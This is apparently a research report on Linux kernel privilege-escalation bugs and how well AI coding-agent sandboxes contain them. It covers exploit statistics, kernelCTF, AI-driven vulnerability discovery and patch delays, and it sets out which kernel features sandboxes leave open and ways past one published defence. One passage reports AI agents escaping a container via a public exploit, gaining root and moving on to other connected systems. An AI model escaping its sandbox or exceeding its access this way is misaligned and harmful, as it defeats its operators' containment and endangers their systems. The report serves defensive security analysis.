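Lin and colleagues ran the exploits as published. Most of the exploit writers wanted root on an ordinary machine and had no reason to account for containers. An attacker who wants to break out of one can rewrite an exploit's last steps, as long as the sandbox still lets the process trigger the bug.

The researchers' own defence stopped all 11 exploits in the second row, but this perfect score can mislead because the exploits all followed the same four steps. Each one located the kernel's code in memory, overwrote a pointer to a kernel function, switched off two processor protections, and called the kernel function that assigns new privileges to a process. The defence changed fewer than ten lines of that last function so that it refused to give a process in a container more privileges than it already had.

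The defence stopped every exploit in the sample because they all called the same kernel function, but it did not fix the underlying bugs. The researchers acknowledged that an attacker could avoid the function by writing to the process's record directly. An attacker could also call a different kernel function to move the process out of its namespaces.

The sample also predates io_uring and every kernel bug described so far except Dirty COW. Docker has since tightened its filter several times, so 87% is not a reliable estimate of the success rate of today's containers.

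### What Google's bounty says about user namespaces

kernelCTF, Google's reward programme for kernel exploits, gives a more recent sample. Google runs machines with particular kernel versions, each holding a secret called a flag. A researcher who exploits a kernel bug there and reads the flag can claim a reward, and must later publish the exploit. The bug may be a zero-day or one that developers have already fixed.

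When its programme was about to move from Linux 6.1 to 6.6, Google offered $21,337 for an exploit of the newest long-term kernel. It added $10,000 if the exploit worked in at least 90% of runs and $20,000 if it worked without unprivileged user namespaces. The bonus for a zero-day was also $20,000. On machines running Google's container operating system, an exploit earned $21,000 if it used neither user namespaces nor io_uring, and half that if it used either.

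Google was therefore willing to pay almost twice the basic reward for an exploit that worked without user namespaces. The higher reward doesn't measure how much harder such exploits are to find or write, because Google may also value them more for threatening systems where it has already restricted user namespaces.

The slides for *More Bang for Your Bug*, from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference, break a typical exploit from Google's kernelCTF programme into nine steps, the first of which is creating a new namespace to reach the vulnerable code. According to the slides, every kernel version in the programme has had a public root exploit. Restricting user namespaces may make exploits rarer, but the kernelCTF results show that any given kernel is unlikely to be free of them.

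The share of exploits that need user namespaces is uncertain. Loutfi's 44% figure had appeared earlier in *Update unprivileged_userns_restriction*, a change to AppArmor's documentation by Johansen (2023). Both link to the same Google post, so they are probably repeating one claim. On the kernel mailing list, a developer recalled that four of five hacks at Pwn2Own 2023, a hacking contest, had used user namespaces, but five hacks are too few to give a reliable percentage.

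Google (2023) found that 60% of a year's submissions exploited io_uring. If the 44% figure is right and describes the same submissions, a sandbox that blocks both io_uring and user namespaces would have stopped between 60% and 100% of them. It would have stopped 60% if every exploit that needed a user namespace also used io_uring, and all of them if the two groups overlapped as little as possible.

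### How the rules shape the sample

Google pays only for the first successful submission against each new version of the long-term kernel, which encourages researchers to use whatever bug they can exploit fastest. It also pays only once per bug on each target. A bug that would have let an attacker into millions of machines counts the same as one that works on only a few configurations.

Google has changed the targets too. After many io_uring exploits, it turned io_uring off on the long-term kernel, and it planned to turn off nf_tables, the packet filter, from version 6.6. Later submissions against that target therefore can't be used to judge how common bugs in either feature are. The bonus for avoiding user namespaces also draws researchers towards bugs that don't need them, so a fall in the share of exploits that use user namespaces could simply be a result of the bonus.

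By Chung's count, only around ten of roughly 130 kernelCTF bounty bugs, or about 8%, might gain root on Android, which is a very restrictive system.

### Testing which kernel features a sandbox leaves open

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products that run AI-generated code. They checked which of 14 features a program inside each sandbox could reach. Each feature is associated with a known family of kernel exploits or container escapes. For example, the ability to create a user namespace is associated with a family that includes CVE-2022-0185 and CVE-2024-1086. They decided against running old exploits, because each run tests a single exploit and not the type of bug behind it.

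Nine of the 14 features are system calls, including io_uring, ptrace and the call that loads small programs into the kernel. Three are device files, and two are system settings that a confined program should not be able to change. All the tests ran on one server with Linux 6.8, using each product's default settings.

The container product, Daytona, left 11 of the 14 reachable. E2B, which runs each sandbox in a small Firecracker virtual machine, left seven. gVisor, which handles most system calls itself, left five. Two other products based on small virtual machines left 11 and 12.

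Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that a reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable. Their test shows only that a request reached the code that handles it. An attacker still needs a bug in that code on that kernel version, and the sandbox's other restrictions may stop the exploit later.

The warning matters for their own results. Arrakis, one of the virtual machine products, scored 12, a worse score than the container's. But a virtual machine has its own kernel, so the same reachable feature carries a different risk there.

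Daytona is also unrepresentative of ordinary containers because it starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off the default seccomp filter and AppArmor. Docker's normal filter blocks io_uring and the creation of user namespaces, so a default container would score lower than 11.

The scores also don't measure the share of bugs a sandbox blocks, because each feature counts equally whether researchers have found one exploitable bug in it or dozens. A sandbox could block all 14 features and still be open to most of the 2026 bugs. The list omits the unusual socket types behind Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and PinTheft, and the pipe, lock and event calls behind Dirty Pipe, GhostLock and Bad Epoll.

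### Does blocking a feature stop the exploits that use it?

Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 public exploits for 102 kernel vulnerabilities since 2015 and worked out which of 51 kernel defences each exploit could get past. The exploits came from contests, conferences, research papers and security blogs. The defences are part of the kernel itself, not sandboxes, but some also work by taking a feature away from ordinary users.

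One such defence stops ordinary users from loading BPF programs into the kernel. It blocked all nine exploits that depended on a malformed BPF program to gain control of kernel memory, because they could no longer reach the faulty code. Those nine were only 7% of the sample.

Restricting features that attackers use worked much less well. Many exploits use a memory feature called userfaultfd to pause the kernel at a convenient moment. Hu and colleagues considered a restriction on userfaultfd relevant to 68 exploits, but 66 of them could get past it. Horn's exploit for Chrome's sandbox got around a similar restriction.

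Some defences work well even though they leave the bug reachable. At most six of 70 exploits could get past checks that restrict where the kernel's code may jump. Still, 31 of the 51 defences could be defeated by at least one public exploit. The sample leaves out exploits that governments and criminals keep secret, so the number of defences that can be defeated may be higher.

### A range for agent sandboxes

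An unconfined program could use some bugs to gain root. The useful figure for a coding agent is the share of those bugs that a confined command on the same machine could still reach, which depends mainly on how strict the sandbox is.

A strict sandbox that blocks io_uring and unusual sockets, prevents commands from creating user namespaces, and gives them no capabilities might still let through roughly 10% to 40% of known exploits. The samples don't support a more precise range. The lowest estimates for similar confinement are Chung's 8% for Android and the 13% that Lin and colleagues measured in Docker. The highest are 40%, the share of Google's submissions that could still work, and 36%, from the 11 bugs compared across agents earlier, from Dirty COW to PinTheft. Four of those 11 can be reached through ordinary calls that such a sandbox has to allow.

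A loose sandbox uses bubblewrap to control files and network connections but leaves user namespaces and most socket types available. In the recount of the Docker exploits, 47% to 63% would still work against such a sandbox, and Claude Code's documented filter would have stopped none of the 11 bugs. A reasonable estimate is that about half to nearly all known exploits would work against a loose sandbox.

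Both ranges are probably biased upward where they rely on the 11 bugs. Bugs become famous partly because they work on many machines, and those that need a rare module or an unusual configuration get less attention. The Docker figures are biased downward because nobody adapted the exploits to the container.

Codex can fall in or near either range, depending on its network access. With network access off, on a system that doesn't restrict user namespaces, its filter would have left five of the 11 bugs (45%) reachable, slightly above the strict range. With full network access, all 11 would have been reachable.

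## How many such bugs are there, and how fast are they being found?

The kernel project issued 2,308 CVEs in the first half of 2026, but by early December, root exploits had been published that year for only about 15 to 30 kernel bugs. Neither number shows how many exploitable bugs the kernel contains. In November, OpenAI reported that its AI agents had written working root exploits for 948 kernel bugs in a single run, though only 21 of them worked on Google's hardened test system.

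### What a CVE count measures

On 13 February 2024 the kernel project took over assigning CVEs to its own bugs, and it began issuing about ten times as many as outside organisations had before. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Three or four senior developers review every change that goes into a stable kernel and vote on whether it needs a CVE. Their rule is to assign one to "anything that fixes a weakness or an unexpected result". They don't rate severity, because they cannot know how each kernel will be used.

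This rule made Linux the third-largest issuer of CVEs in 2024 and the largest in 2025, according to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, sees the high count as a sign of fuller reporting. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026) reports that Microsoft had 843 CVEs and Apple 284 in the first half of 2026, but that Kroah-Hartman says such companies report only the problems they class as high. In a message quoted by Meissner, Peter Gutmann asked whether the large number of kernel CVEs was part of a "malicious compliance approach", meaning following rules so literally that it defeats their purpose.

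Monthly totals can also jump because the project sometimes assigns CVEs in bulk to fixes from earlier years. Spengler (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs hit a record pace in May*, reports that this backfilling inflated the totals for May 2024, February 2025 and December 2025. He found no backfilling in the spring of 2026, when the count rose from 177 in March to 378 in April and 892 by late May. In July, Schaumann counted 432 new kernel CVEs within about 31 hours.

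The number of CVEs per kernel release also rose. TechSpot (2026) reports about 500 per release from Linux 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 from 7.0 on, and more than 1,500 in 7.2. AI tools found most of the recent ones. The great majority are minor or affect obsolete drivers and features.

Severity scores, which outside databases assign, don't help much in picking out the dangerous bugs. Przymus and colleagues found that over 95% of the scored kernel CVEs had the same values for five of the score's main components. Copy Fail scored 7.8 out of 10, which gave little hint of how dangerous it turned out to be.

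### How many CVEs become root exploits

Sultan Alsawaf, a kernel developer at the Linux vendor CIQ, used Anthropic's Claude models to sort all 481 kernel CVEs published between 1 July and 23 July 2026. He used cheaper models to screen the descriptions and read the fixes, then a stronger model to analyse the source code for the 63 bugs that still looked serious. He ran a further pass to try to refute the 27 that remained. The job cost about $192.

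Of the nine bugs that remained, five allow attacks over a network, one lets a virtual machine attack its host, and three could help a local process gain root, all in special configurations. On this evidence, fewer than 1% of kernel CVEs could plausibly be used to gain root, and Alsawaf concluded that none of the 481 was a general emergency.

But the models had dismissed CVE-2026-53362, a bug in the kernel's networking code, partly because developers had already fixed it. Four days earlier, AI agents in an OpenAI environment had used that bug to escape a container and gain root on the machine underneath, according to SecurityWeek. The agents didn't need to discover a new bug, because they noticed that the machine's kernel had a recent public vulnerability, downloaded an exploit and adapted it. They then moved on to other connected systems.

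The models also dismissed Januscape, a virtual machine escape, because a fix existed, even though an exploit was already public. Triage that treats fixed bugs as harmless will miss n-days, the known bugs that attackers exploit on unpatched systems.

The share of CVEs with known exploits also depends on how many people try to write them. In OpenAI's November run, the agents reproduced 1,724 bugs and gained root with 948 of them, or 55%. The agents had looked for promising bugs, so the percentage doesn't apply to ordinary CVEs. Still, the result suggests that many bugs have no known exploit only because nobody has spent the time to write one.

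### How long bugs stay hidden

Przymus and colleagues studied 6,464 CVEs in six long-term kernel series, from 5.4 to 6.12. For each bug, they looked for the change that introduced it and the change that fixed it. They used survival analysis to estimate the chance that a bug remains unfixed at a given age. If 100 bugs have lasted 1,000 days and developers fix two of them that day, the estimated chance of lasting longer is multiplied by 0.98. Multiplying these fractions together over time gives a curve, and the median lifetime is the age at which the curve falls to one half.

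The median time from a bug's introduction to its fix was 1,976 days, or about 5.4 years. Developers fixed over 89% of the bugs more than a year after introducing them, and only 1.4% within a month. The median was 2,115 days for bugs rated critical and 1,562 days for those rated low.

The dates are approximate. The kernel's current record of changes starts in April 2005, so many older bugs appear to date from that month. The study also counts a bug once for each kernel version it affects, which gives more weight to bugs found in many versions and probably raises the median.

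The median was about three years for the 6.12 series and more than seven for 5.4. The researchers conclude that newer kernels receive fixes sooner. Some of the difference must also come from the age of the series, since 5.4 came out in 2019 and many of its bugs were there from the start.

Bugs that lead to root exploits vary just as much in age. Of eight well-known ones, from Dirty COW to OVSwrap, four lasted three years or less and four lasted about nine years or more. *Linux users beware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another in November, the 12-year-old NFS2ROOT.

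These figures cover only bugs that someone has found. They show how old a bug tends to be when someone fixes it, but a kernel could also contain many undiscovered bugs that last for decades.

### Counting the public root exploits of 2026

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) has nine entries, dated from 18 May to 7 July. One is Januscape, which attacks the host from inside a virtual machine. The other eight cover ten bugs, because one entry includes both Fragnesia and the two bugs that make up Dirty Frag.

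The count below extends the tracker to early December. It includes a bug if an ordinary local process can use it to gain root through the kernel and someone published or publicly demonstrated a working exploit in 2026. Each bug counts once, even if it has several exploits. The count uses the month of disclosure or of the first known exploit, because the tracker's dates can be later. For example, the tracker lists Copy Fail under 18 May, almost three weeks after Theori disclosed it.

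| Month | Bugs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| April | Copy Fail | 1 |
| May | Dirty Frag (two bugs), Fragnesia, Dirty Decrypt, PinTheft, DirtyClone, CIFSwitch | 7 |
| June | CVE-2026-23111, pedit COW | 2 |
| July | Bad Epoll, GhostLock, CVE-2026-53362, OVSwrap | 4 |
| October | One bug with a public root exploit and no merged fix | 1 |
| Total | | 15 |

Fourteen of the 15 became public between 29 April and 28 July, about one a week. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) is the source for the October bug. A stricter count might leave out CIFSwitch, which the tracker lists under a set of helper programs that run outside the kernel.

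The true total is probably higher. *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), from the Russian open-source news site OpenNET, links to accounts of a batch of ten kernel bugs that give root access, a container escape called PwnEscape, and a root bug called Frag Gap. Intruder's *CVE-2026-53266* (2026) lists a known exploit for another local bug, which can change cached file pages. Linux Magazine's *AI Helped Develop a Linux Exploit* mentions an exploit on CentOS Stream 9 and a separate root flaw found by the security firm Qualys.

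Adding these and NFS2ROOT would bring the total to 31. Some may be the same bug under two names, and some may have no public exploit that gains root, so 15 is the more reliable count.

The rule leaves out flaws exploited over a network, such as the October flaw described in The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026). Anthropic exploited that flaw to run commands as root on certain servers. The rule also leaves out the 948 bugs that OpenAI reported to maintainers, and exploits known only from Google's kernelCTF.

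Earlier years are hard to count in the same way. Hu and colleagues' review covered 102 kernel vulnerabilities with public exploits since 2015, or roughly ten a year, and 2026 had one and a half to three times that many. But the review included only a selection of them, so the real earlier rate was higher and the increase smaller.

kernelCTF has kept more consistent records. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, found 116 cases there from 2023 to late November 2025, an average of about 40 a year. OpenNET gives 26 root exploits for 2026, as of early November. The contest therefore shows no surge at all, but its limits on rewards and targets could easily hide an increase in the number of exploitable bugs that researchers know about.

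### What AI has done to the supply

Reports to the kernel's private security list have risen much faster than public exploits. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle them, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the past year that grew to perhaps ten a week, and the extra reports were worthless AI output. Since the beginning of 2026 the list had received five to ten a day, more than ten times the rate two years earlier.

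The reports also became more accurate. "Now most of these reports are correct", Tarreau wrote, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Different people also began reporting the same bug every day, which had never happened before. In May, Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to TechSpot.

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used the company's coding agent to find several remotely exploitable bugs in the Linux kernel, including one that had been there for 23 years. "I have never found one of these in my life before", he told a conference, as quoted in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026).

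By June 2026, OpenAI's security initiative had produced 24 local root exploits for Linux, according to The Hacker News (2026). OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that by November a single run had produced 948, at a cost of $1.2 million. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes the stages. One group of agents chose promising parts of the code and another looked for suspicious logic. A third tried to reproduce each bug in a virtual machine, and a fourth built exploits that had to get past the kernel's usual defences. Agents also drafted patches, and people checked the results.

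Each root exploit cost about $1,280. Contests pay $20,000 to $70,000 for a comparable one, according to OpenNET. The agents examined 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel's code. They had picked the parts most likely to contain bugs, so multiplying the 948 bugs found there by 14 would not give a sound estimate of the total.

The 948 exploits worked on typical Linux distributions, but only 21 of them, about 2%, worked on kernelCTF's system, which exposes much less code to an attacker. This is well below the 10% to 40% of known exploits that a strict agent sandbox might let through. The figures aren't directly comparable, because kernelCTF tests a hardened kernel and not a coding agent's sandbox, and the agents may not have tried to adapt every exploit to it. Still, most of the newly found bugs seem to be in code that a machine can do without.

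Even 21 is a lot for one run, given that all of kernelCTF's participants together had produced 26 root exploits in 2026. It may also be a small part of what remains. If researchers found about 40 bugs a year in kernelCTF, and each had been in the kernel for about five years, around 200 such bugs must have been present but undiscovered at any one time. This assumes that developers introduce bugs about as fast as others find them. The number for today's more restricted targets is probably lower.

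### From a published fix to a working trigger

AI can also help an attacker use bugs that developers have already fixed. A patch shows which code was wrong, but the attacker still has to work out how to trigger the bug. Pu and colleagues tested how well an AI agent could do this by giving it the patch for a known bug and a kernel from just before the fix. The agent could read the source code, run programs in a virtual machine and inspect the kernel with a debugger, but could not search the internet.

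The test used 100 of the 116 kernelCTF cases, leaving out those whose fix was not in the mainline kernel or whose old kernel would not start in the test setup. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered 56 of the 100 bugs in one run, taking an average of 19 minutes and $4 per bug, including failures. Repeated attempts raised the total to 64. A second model, on a lower reasoning setting, triggered 47. The agent also succeeded with bugs reported after the models' training data ended, so it was not relying only on memorized exploits.

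To succeed, the agent only had to crash the kernel, not gain root. The test kernels included a memory-error detector that stops the kernel as soon as damage occurs, which makes crashes easier to produce. The researchers checked the main model's successes by hand and rejected those where it had cheated. Getting from such a crash to root usually takes much more work, so the 56% is not the share of patches that this agent could have turned into root exploits.

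The models in the study date from 2025. OpenAI's run in November 2026 shows that newer agents can often complete the remaining steps, though that run started from source code rather than patches. The agents that used CVE-2026-53362 didn't need either ability, because someone had already published an exploit.

### A backlog or a lasting increase?

One explanation for the surge is that AI tools are clearing a backlog. Most kernel bugs are years old when someone fixes them, so a sudden improvement in searching would turn up many at once, and the number of new finds would later fall. The duplicate reports fit this explanation, because people searching a nearly endless supply would seldom find the same bug. The run of page cache exploits in the spring fits it too. After Copy Fail showed that unusual code could write to cached file pages, others looked for the same mistake elsewhere, and only a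 limited number of places could contain it. Maintainers have also removed old drivers and a telephone networking subsystem that had dozens of CVEs.

The rate may instead stay high, because developers keep adding code. Przymus and colleagues found that most of the bugs they examined closely came from large new features or reorganisations, not from careless work. Fixes introduce bugs too, as the first GhostLock patch did. OpenAI also reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, so the backlog grows each time the tools improve. In *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports*, Tarreau seems to expect lasting change, predicting that software makers who publish a release and then disappear will have to start doing maintenance "for real".

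Both could be true of different parts of the kernel. Developers may soon have found all the places where the kernel writes to cached pages by mistake, while race conditions like Bad Epoll, which Anthropic's Mythos missed, remain hard to find. A fall in the number of reports would therefore show that current tools were finding fewer bugs, but it would not prove that the kernel had become safe.

The ages of newly found bugs would help show whether a backlog is being cleared. If it is, the number of newly found bugs that were introduced before 2024, for example, should fall from one quarter to the next. If the total number of finds stays high while the bugs get younger, developers are introducing bugs about as fast as the tools can find them. Applying Przymus and colleagues' method to the CVEs of 2026 could show which is happening, provided that each bug is counted only once.

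An even better test would be for OpenAI to repeat a search with the same models, code and budget after maintainers have applied the fixes. If the models found few new bugs, they would already have found nearly all the bugs they can find. A stronger model could then search the same code, and if it found many more, that would show how much the apparent size of the backlog depends on the tool.

The overlap between independent searches can be used to estimate the total number of bugs. Suppose one team finds 300 bugs and another finds 200, with 100 in common. The second team has found a third of the first team's bugs, so its 200 are probably about a third of all the bugs, which puts the total at around 600. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that a third of the flaws found in OpenAI's run were being publicly discussed. If other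 people had found those bugs independently, they had found about a third of what OpenAI's agents could find. But teams that use similar models will tend to find the same easy bugs, which makes the estimate too low.

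## How long does a fix take to reach a developer's machine?

The fix for Copy Fail took a month to get from the mainline kernel to Debian 11, and almost seven weeks to reach the kernel that most Ubuntu 24.04 desktops run. By then a working exploit had been public for 20 days. Other bugs have left machines exposed for shorter or much longer periods. The final step is a restart, which is usually up to the developer, and there seems to be no published data on how long developers put it off.

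### From mainline to a running kernel

A fix passes from mainline to the stable series and then to each distribution's kernel. Some stable series last only two or three months, while the long-term ones last for years. If the code in an older series differs too much from mainline, someone has to rewrite the fix. Each distribution also has to test its new kernel before publishing a package.

Ubuntu has installed security updates automatically by default since version 16.04, usually within 24 hours of their release, according to *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Stanescu, 2026). But the machine keeps running the old kernel until someone restarts it. The package manager already lists the new version as installed, so a developer who checks only for pending updates may wrongly think the machine is safe. Closing a laptop's lid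 doesn't load the new kernel, because the old one resumes when the lid opens.

### How fast distributions copied fixes up to 2024

*An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how long patches took to get from mainline to distribution kernels, using 21 kernel branches from eight distributions. Most of those branches are now old, so the figures are not a guide to today's delays.

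| Distribution | How it took patches | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Arch, Fedora | Moved to a new kernel version every two to three months | Almost all patches arrived within 100 days |
| Amazon Linux 2, Android | Mostly from the long-term series | About 20% took 100 days or more |
| Ubuntu 18.04 | In batches from stable and long-term series | 20% of the batched patches took more than 150 days |
| Oracle | In batches from stable and long-term series | About 20% took over 100 days after reaching the long-term series |
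| SUSE Linux Enterprise | Mostly picked from mainline one by one | About 20% took over 300 days |
| Debian | From the long-term series, only for features it enables | Fewest patches of the distributions that stay on one version |

Arch and Fedora were fast because each new kernel version came with all the fixes made so far, but it also came with all the new bugs. Distributions that stayed on one version took in only about 2% to 18% of the bugs introduced in mainline during the same period. An old kernel can therefore be safer against a recent bug such as Bad Epoll, which affects only version 6.4 and later.

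Some of the delay arose before the distributions were involved. In the newest long-term series, about 5% of patches took more than 100 days to arrive from mainline, compared with 15% to 25% in older series. Maintainers passed over about 30% of patches and came back to them after copying later ones. Half of these took more than 100 days, while all the patches copied in order arrived within about 80 days. Late patches were more likely to be large and to lack the labels that developers use to mark fixes for the stable kernels.

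Batches could also stop for months. Ubuntu 18.04 once went 144 days without one, and one of Oracle's kernels went 233. Ubuntu's maintainers told Li and colleagues that the company had been busy with other work. They still picked out security fixes during these gaps, and did so more quickly, at 1.7 fixes with CVEs a day compared with 0.58 at other times. When a distribution picked such a fix before the long-term series had it, it was ahead by an average of 74 days.

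So distributions probably fixed bugs they knew to be dangerous faster than the delays for patches in general suggest. But distributions that pick fixes one by one have relied on CVEs to identify the dangerous bugs, and since 2024 the kernel project has issued thousands of CVEs a year. These distributions can now easily miss an important fix, as several did with Copy Fail.

### Copy Fail, from report to repair

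Theori reported Copy Fail privately to the kernel's developers on 23 March 2026, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026). The developers replied the next day, were reviewing patches by 25 March, and put the fix into mainline on 1 April. The developers knew how serious the bug was. *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (James, 2026) quotes Brian Pak, who spoke for the researchers, as saying that their report included a fully working exploit. A message on a public kernel mailing list also mentioned "page-cache exposure" on 27 March.

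The stable kernels 6.18.22 and 6.19.12 came out with the fix on 11 April. But five long-term series, from 5.10 to 6.12, still lacked it on 30 April, according to a message quoted in *CopyFail was not disclosed to Gentoo developer* (James, 2026). Many distributions build their kernels from these series. For their users, Copy Fail was effectively a zero-day when the exploit came out, although mainline had contained a fix for four weeks.

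The kernel project assigned the CVE on 22 April, three weeks after the mainline fix. Red Hat learned of the bug that day and rated it only Moderate. The severity score of 7.8 followed on 25 April, with an explanation that made the bug look like a weakness in encryption. The explanation omitted that an attacker could change cached files and stated that the bug did not cross a "separate sandbox boundary". It would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge the danger to sandboxes.

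Theori published its account and the exploit on 29 April. The same day, someone added the attack to Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing and breaking into systems. There were reports of real attacks by 30 April, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), and the US agency CISA added the bug to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May.

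On the day of disclosure, Ubuntu had an interim update ready that stopped the kernel from loading the faulty module. It arrived through the normal automatic updates and didn't require a new kernel, though a machine already using the module might have to restart. Ubuntu 26.04 was not vulnerable.

Blocking the module did not work everywhere because some common enterprise kernels have the code built in, according to a warning James (2026) passed on in *CVE-2026-31431*. Red Hat's kernel is one of them, so its customers had to disable the code with a boot setting and then restart. Blocking the module could also break the few programs that use it, though Rainbolt (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, had not yet seen any fail.

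Debian's *CVE-2026-31431* lists fixed kernels for Debian 11, 12 and 13. Hutchings's *linux security update* (2026), the advisory for Debian 11, is dated 2 May, and Red Hat released its first fixed kernel two days later. Ubuntu took longer. Two of its advisories are dated 19 May. *USN-8277-1* (2026) covers Ubuntu 25.10 and the 6.17 kernel for 24.04, and *USN-8281-1* (2026) covers further kernels, many of them for cloud services. One kernel, built for Microsoft's cloud with government-approved cryptography, was not fixed until June, according to Ubuntu's *Linux kernel (Azure FIPS) vulnerabilities* (2026).

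| Kernel | Date of fix | Days after mainline fix | Days after public exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 11 | 2 May | 31 | 3 |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 | 4 May | 33 | 5 |
| Ubuntu 25.10, and 24.04 with the 6.17 kernel | 19 May | 48 | 20 |
| Ubuntu 24.04 for Azure, government cryptography | 4 June | 64 | 36 |

Docker wrote in its post of 27 May that no kernel patch was available yet on Ubuntu. This was wrong for the 6.17 kernels, because Ubuntu had published its notice eight days earlier. It was still true of the Azure kernel, and Docker may have written the post some time before publishing it. A developer who believed the statement could have put off the restart that would have fixed the problem.

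### Why distributions had no warning

Distributions share a private mailing list, linux-distros, where researchers can tell them about a bug up to 14 days before it becomes public. Nobody told the list about Copy Fail, and the distributions were never part of an embargo, although Docker later wrote that "the embargo broke before distros had fixes ready".

Solar Designer, the founder of Openwall, which hosts the linux-distros list, thought the kernel's security team should have warned the distributions. Greg Kroah-Hartman had suggested that people with support contracts ask their distributions why they had missed the CVE, whose score of 7.8 could be seen as a warning. But Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, found that the kernel project had scored 168 CVEs on the same Saturday, from 7.1 to 9.8, so a 7.8 did not stand out. He asked for a direct message to linux-distros about a week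 before any disclosure likely to attract wide attention.

Kroah-Hartman refused, replying in a message signed greg k-h (2026) that the security team is "NOT allowed to notify anyone" ahead of time because it would then have to tell everyone. He said this was the only policy the legal and government agencies involved had accepted. In another message, also signed greg k-h (2026), he wrote that the team's role ends once a fix is in mainline. He also said his colleagues who assign CVEs could not have known an exploit was about to come out, since nobody has to tell them.

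The debate continued into May, when Emily Shepherd criticised the kernel's instructions to researchers for discouraging them from contacting linux-distros. Greg KH (2026) replied in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, "Great, that's the intention!" He considers the list more trouble than it is worth. He explained that the security and CVE teams are separate groups of volunteers who don't coordinate, and that a CVE usually follows about a month after a fix is released, unless someone asks for one sooner. When Shepherd called the process seemingly hostile, he asked whether she meant hostile to distributions "that do not follow the stable kernel releases".

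A distribution that had installed every update to the 6.12 series would still have been vulnerable on 29 April, because the stable maintainers had not yet added the fix. Following those releases is still good general advice.

Kernel fixes are public as soon as developers merge them, so anyone who recognises what a fix is for can end an embargo, as happened with Dirty Frag a week later. The embargo process also deters researchers. The security firm Qualys wrote in March that the linux-distros list had been "clearly beneficial" in an earlier case, because distributions had tested the patches and prepared their kernels in advance. But Qualys decided to stop using it for kernel bugs because the list's policies and the kernel team's were too different to follow both.

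A week's notice would probably have made a large difference. Red Hat released its first repaired kernel five days after the exploit came out, and Debian 11's took three days, so at the same speed both could have been ready by the day the exploit was published. Ubuntu would have been about six days late even with the full 14 days' notice. These estimates are optimistic if the emergency made everyone work faster than they would have in private. A leak would have done limited harm, because the fix had already been public for weeks and the exploit was about to be.

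Theori could have given this notice itself without any change in the kernel team's policy, because the list's rules let a researcher write to it once a fix exists. Solar Designer acknowledged this but didn't blame researchers for avoiding such an awkward process.

### Exploits long after the fix, or before it

Kernel developers fixed CVE-2026-23111, the packet-filter bug caused by one extra exclamation mark, on 5 February 2026, at least two months before the first public exploits. A developer who restarted once a month, and whose distribution had shipped the fix by the time the exploits appeared, would probably never have been exposed to them.

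In October the order was reversed, and an exploit became public before the fix. On 20 and 21 October, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, sent six reports to the maintainers and to public mailing lists. Mascellino reports that one of them, ZDI-CAN-33367, included a working root exploit, and that the bug had neither a CVE nor a merged fix at the time. The bug is in networking code that the Dirty Frag fix had missed, and it lets an attacker change cached files. TuxCare, which supports older Linux systems, used the exploit to gain root on Debian 12 and 13, Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04, and several other systems.

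At first, no update could have protected those machines. By 23 October, AlmaLinux had a patched kernel in testing but had not released it for general use. Sysdig says that restricting unprivileged user namespaces should block the published exploit, though TuxCare had not confirmed this. A sandbox that prevents the creation of further user namespaces may therefore have given some protection in the days before a patched kernel was released.

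A machine can stay exposed for years if nobody installs the fix. CVE-2022-0492, a bug in the control groups that ration resources, can let a process escape from a container. Developers fixed it in 2022, but in June 2026 Singapore's Cyber Security Agency warned that attackers were exploiting it on unpatched systems (CSA's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026)). A laptop with automatic updates is unlikely to be among them, but a forgotten build server or an old virtual machine image could be. Any machine still open to this bug has also missed four years of other fixes, so it would not help if distributions released fixes faster.

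### When does the exposure window start?

The exposure window starts when an exploit becomes available. For Copy Fail, it may have opened before the obvious date of 29 April, because the fix had been public since 1 April and an attacker could have worked backwards from it. Pu and colleagues found that an AI agent given a patch could often trigger the bug within minutes, though a working root exploit is much harder to build.

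Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, tested the harder task on Android. They gave a commercially available AI model public Linux fixes and asked it to build exploits that start from an ordinary app. It had no access to the wider internet, so it could not copy existing exploits. It triggered 38 of 152 candidate bugs and gained root with 17. A successful exploit took the model a median of 14.3 hours and $321. With failed attempts and screening included, the cost per exploit was $1,692.

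They then traced how long the fixes for those 17 bugs took to reach phones. An Android fix passes through an extra stage, because Google first adds it to a common kernel and then each manufacturer builds firmware for its devices. The fixes that reached one of the common kernel's monthly release branches took a median of 21.5 days to get there. Fixes took a median of 181 days to reach the firmware of Google's own Pixel 9 and Pixel 10.

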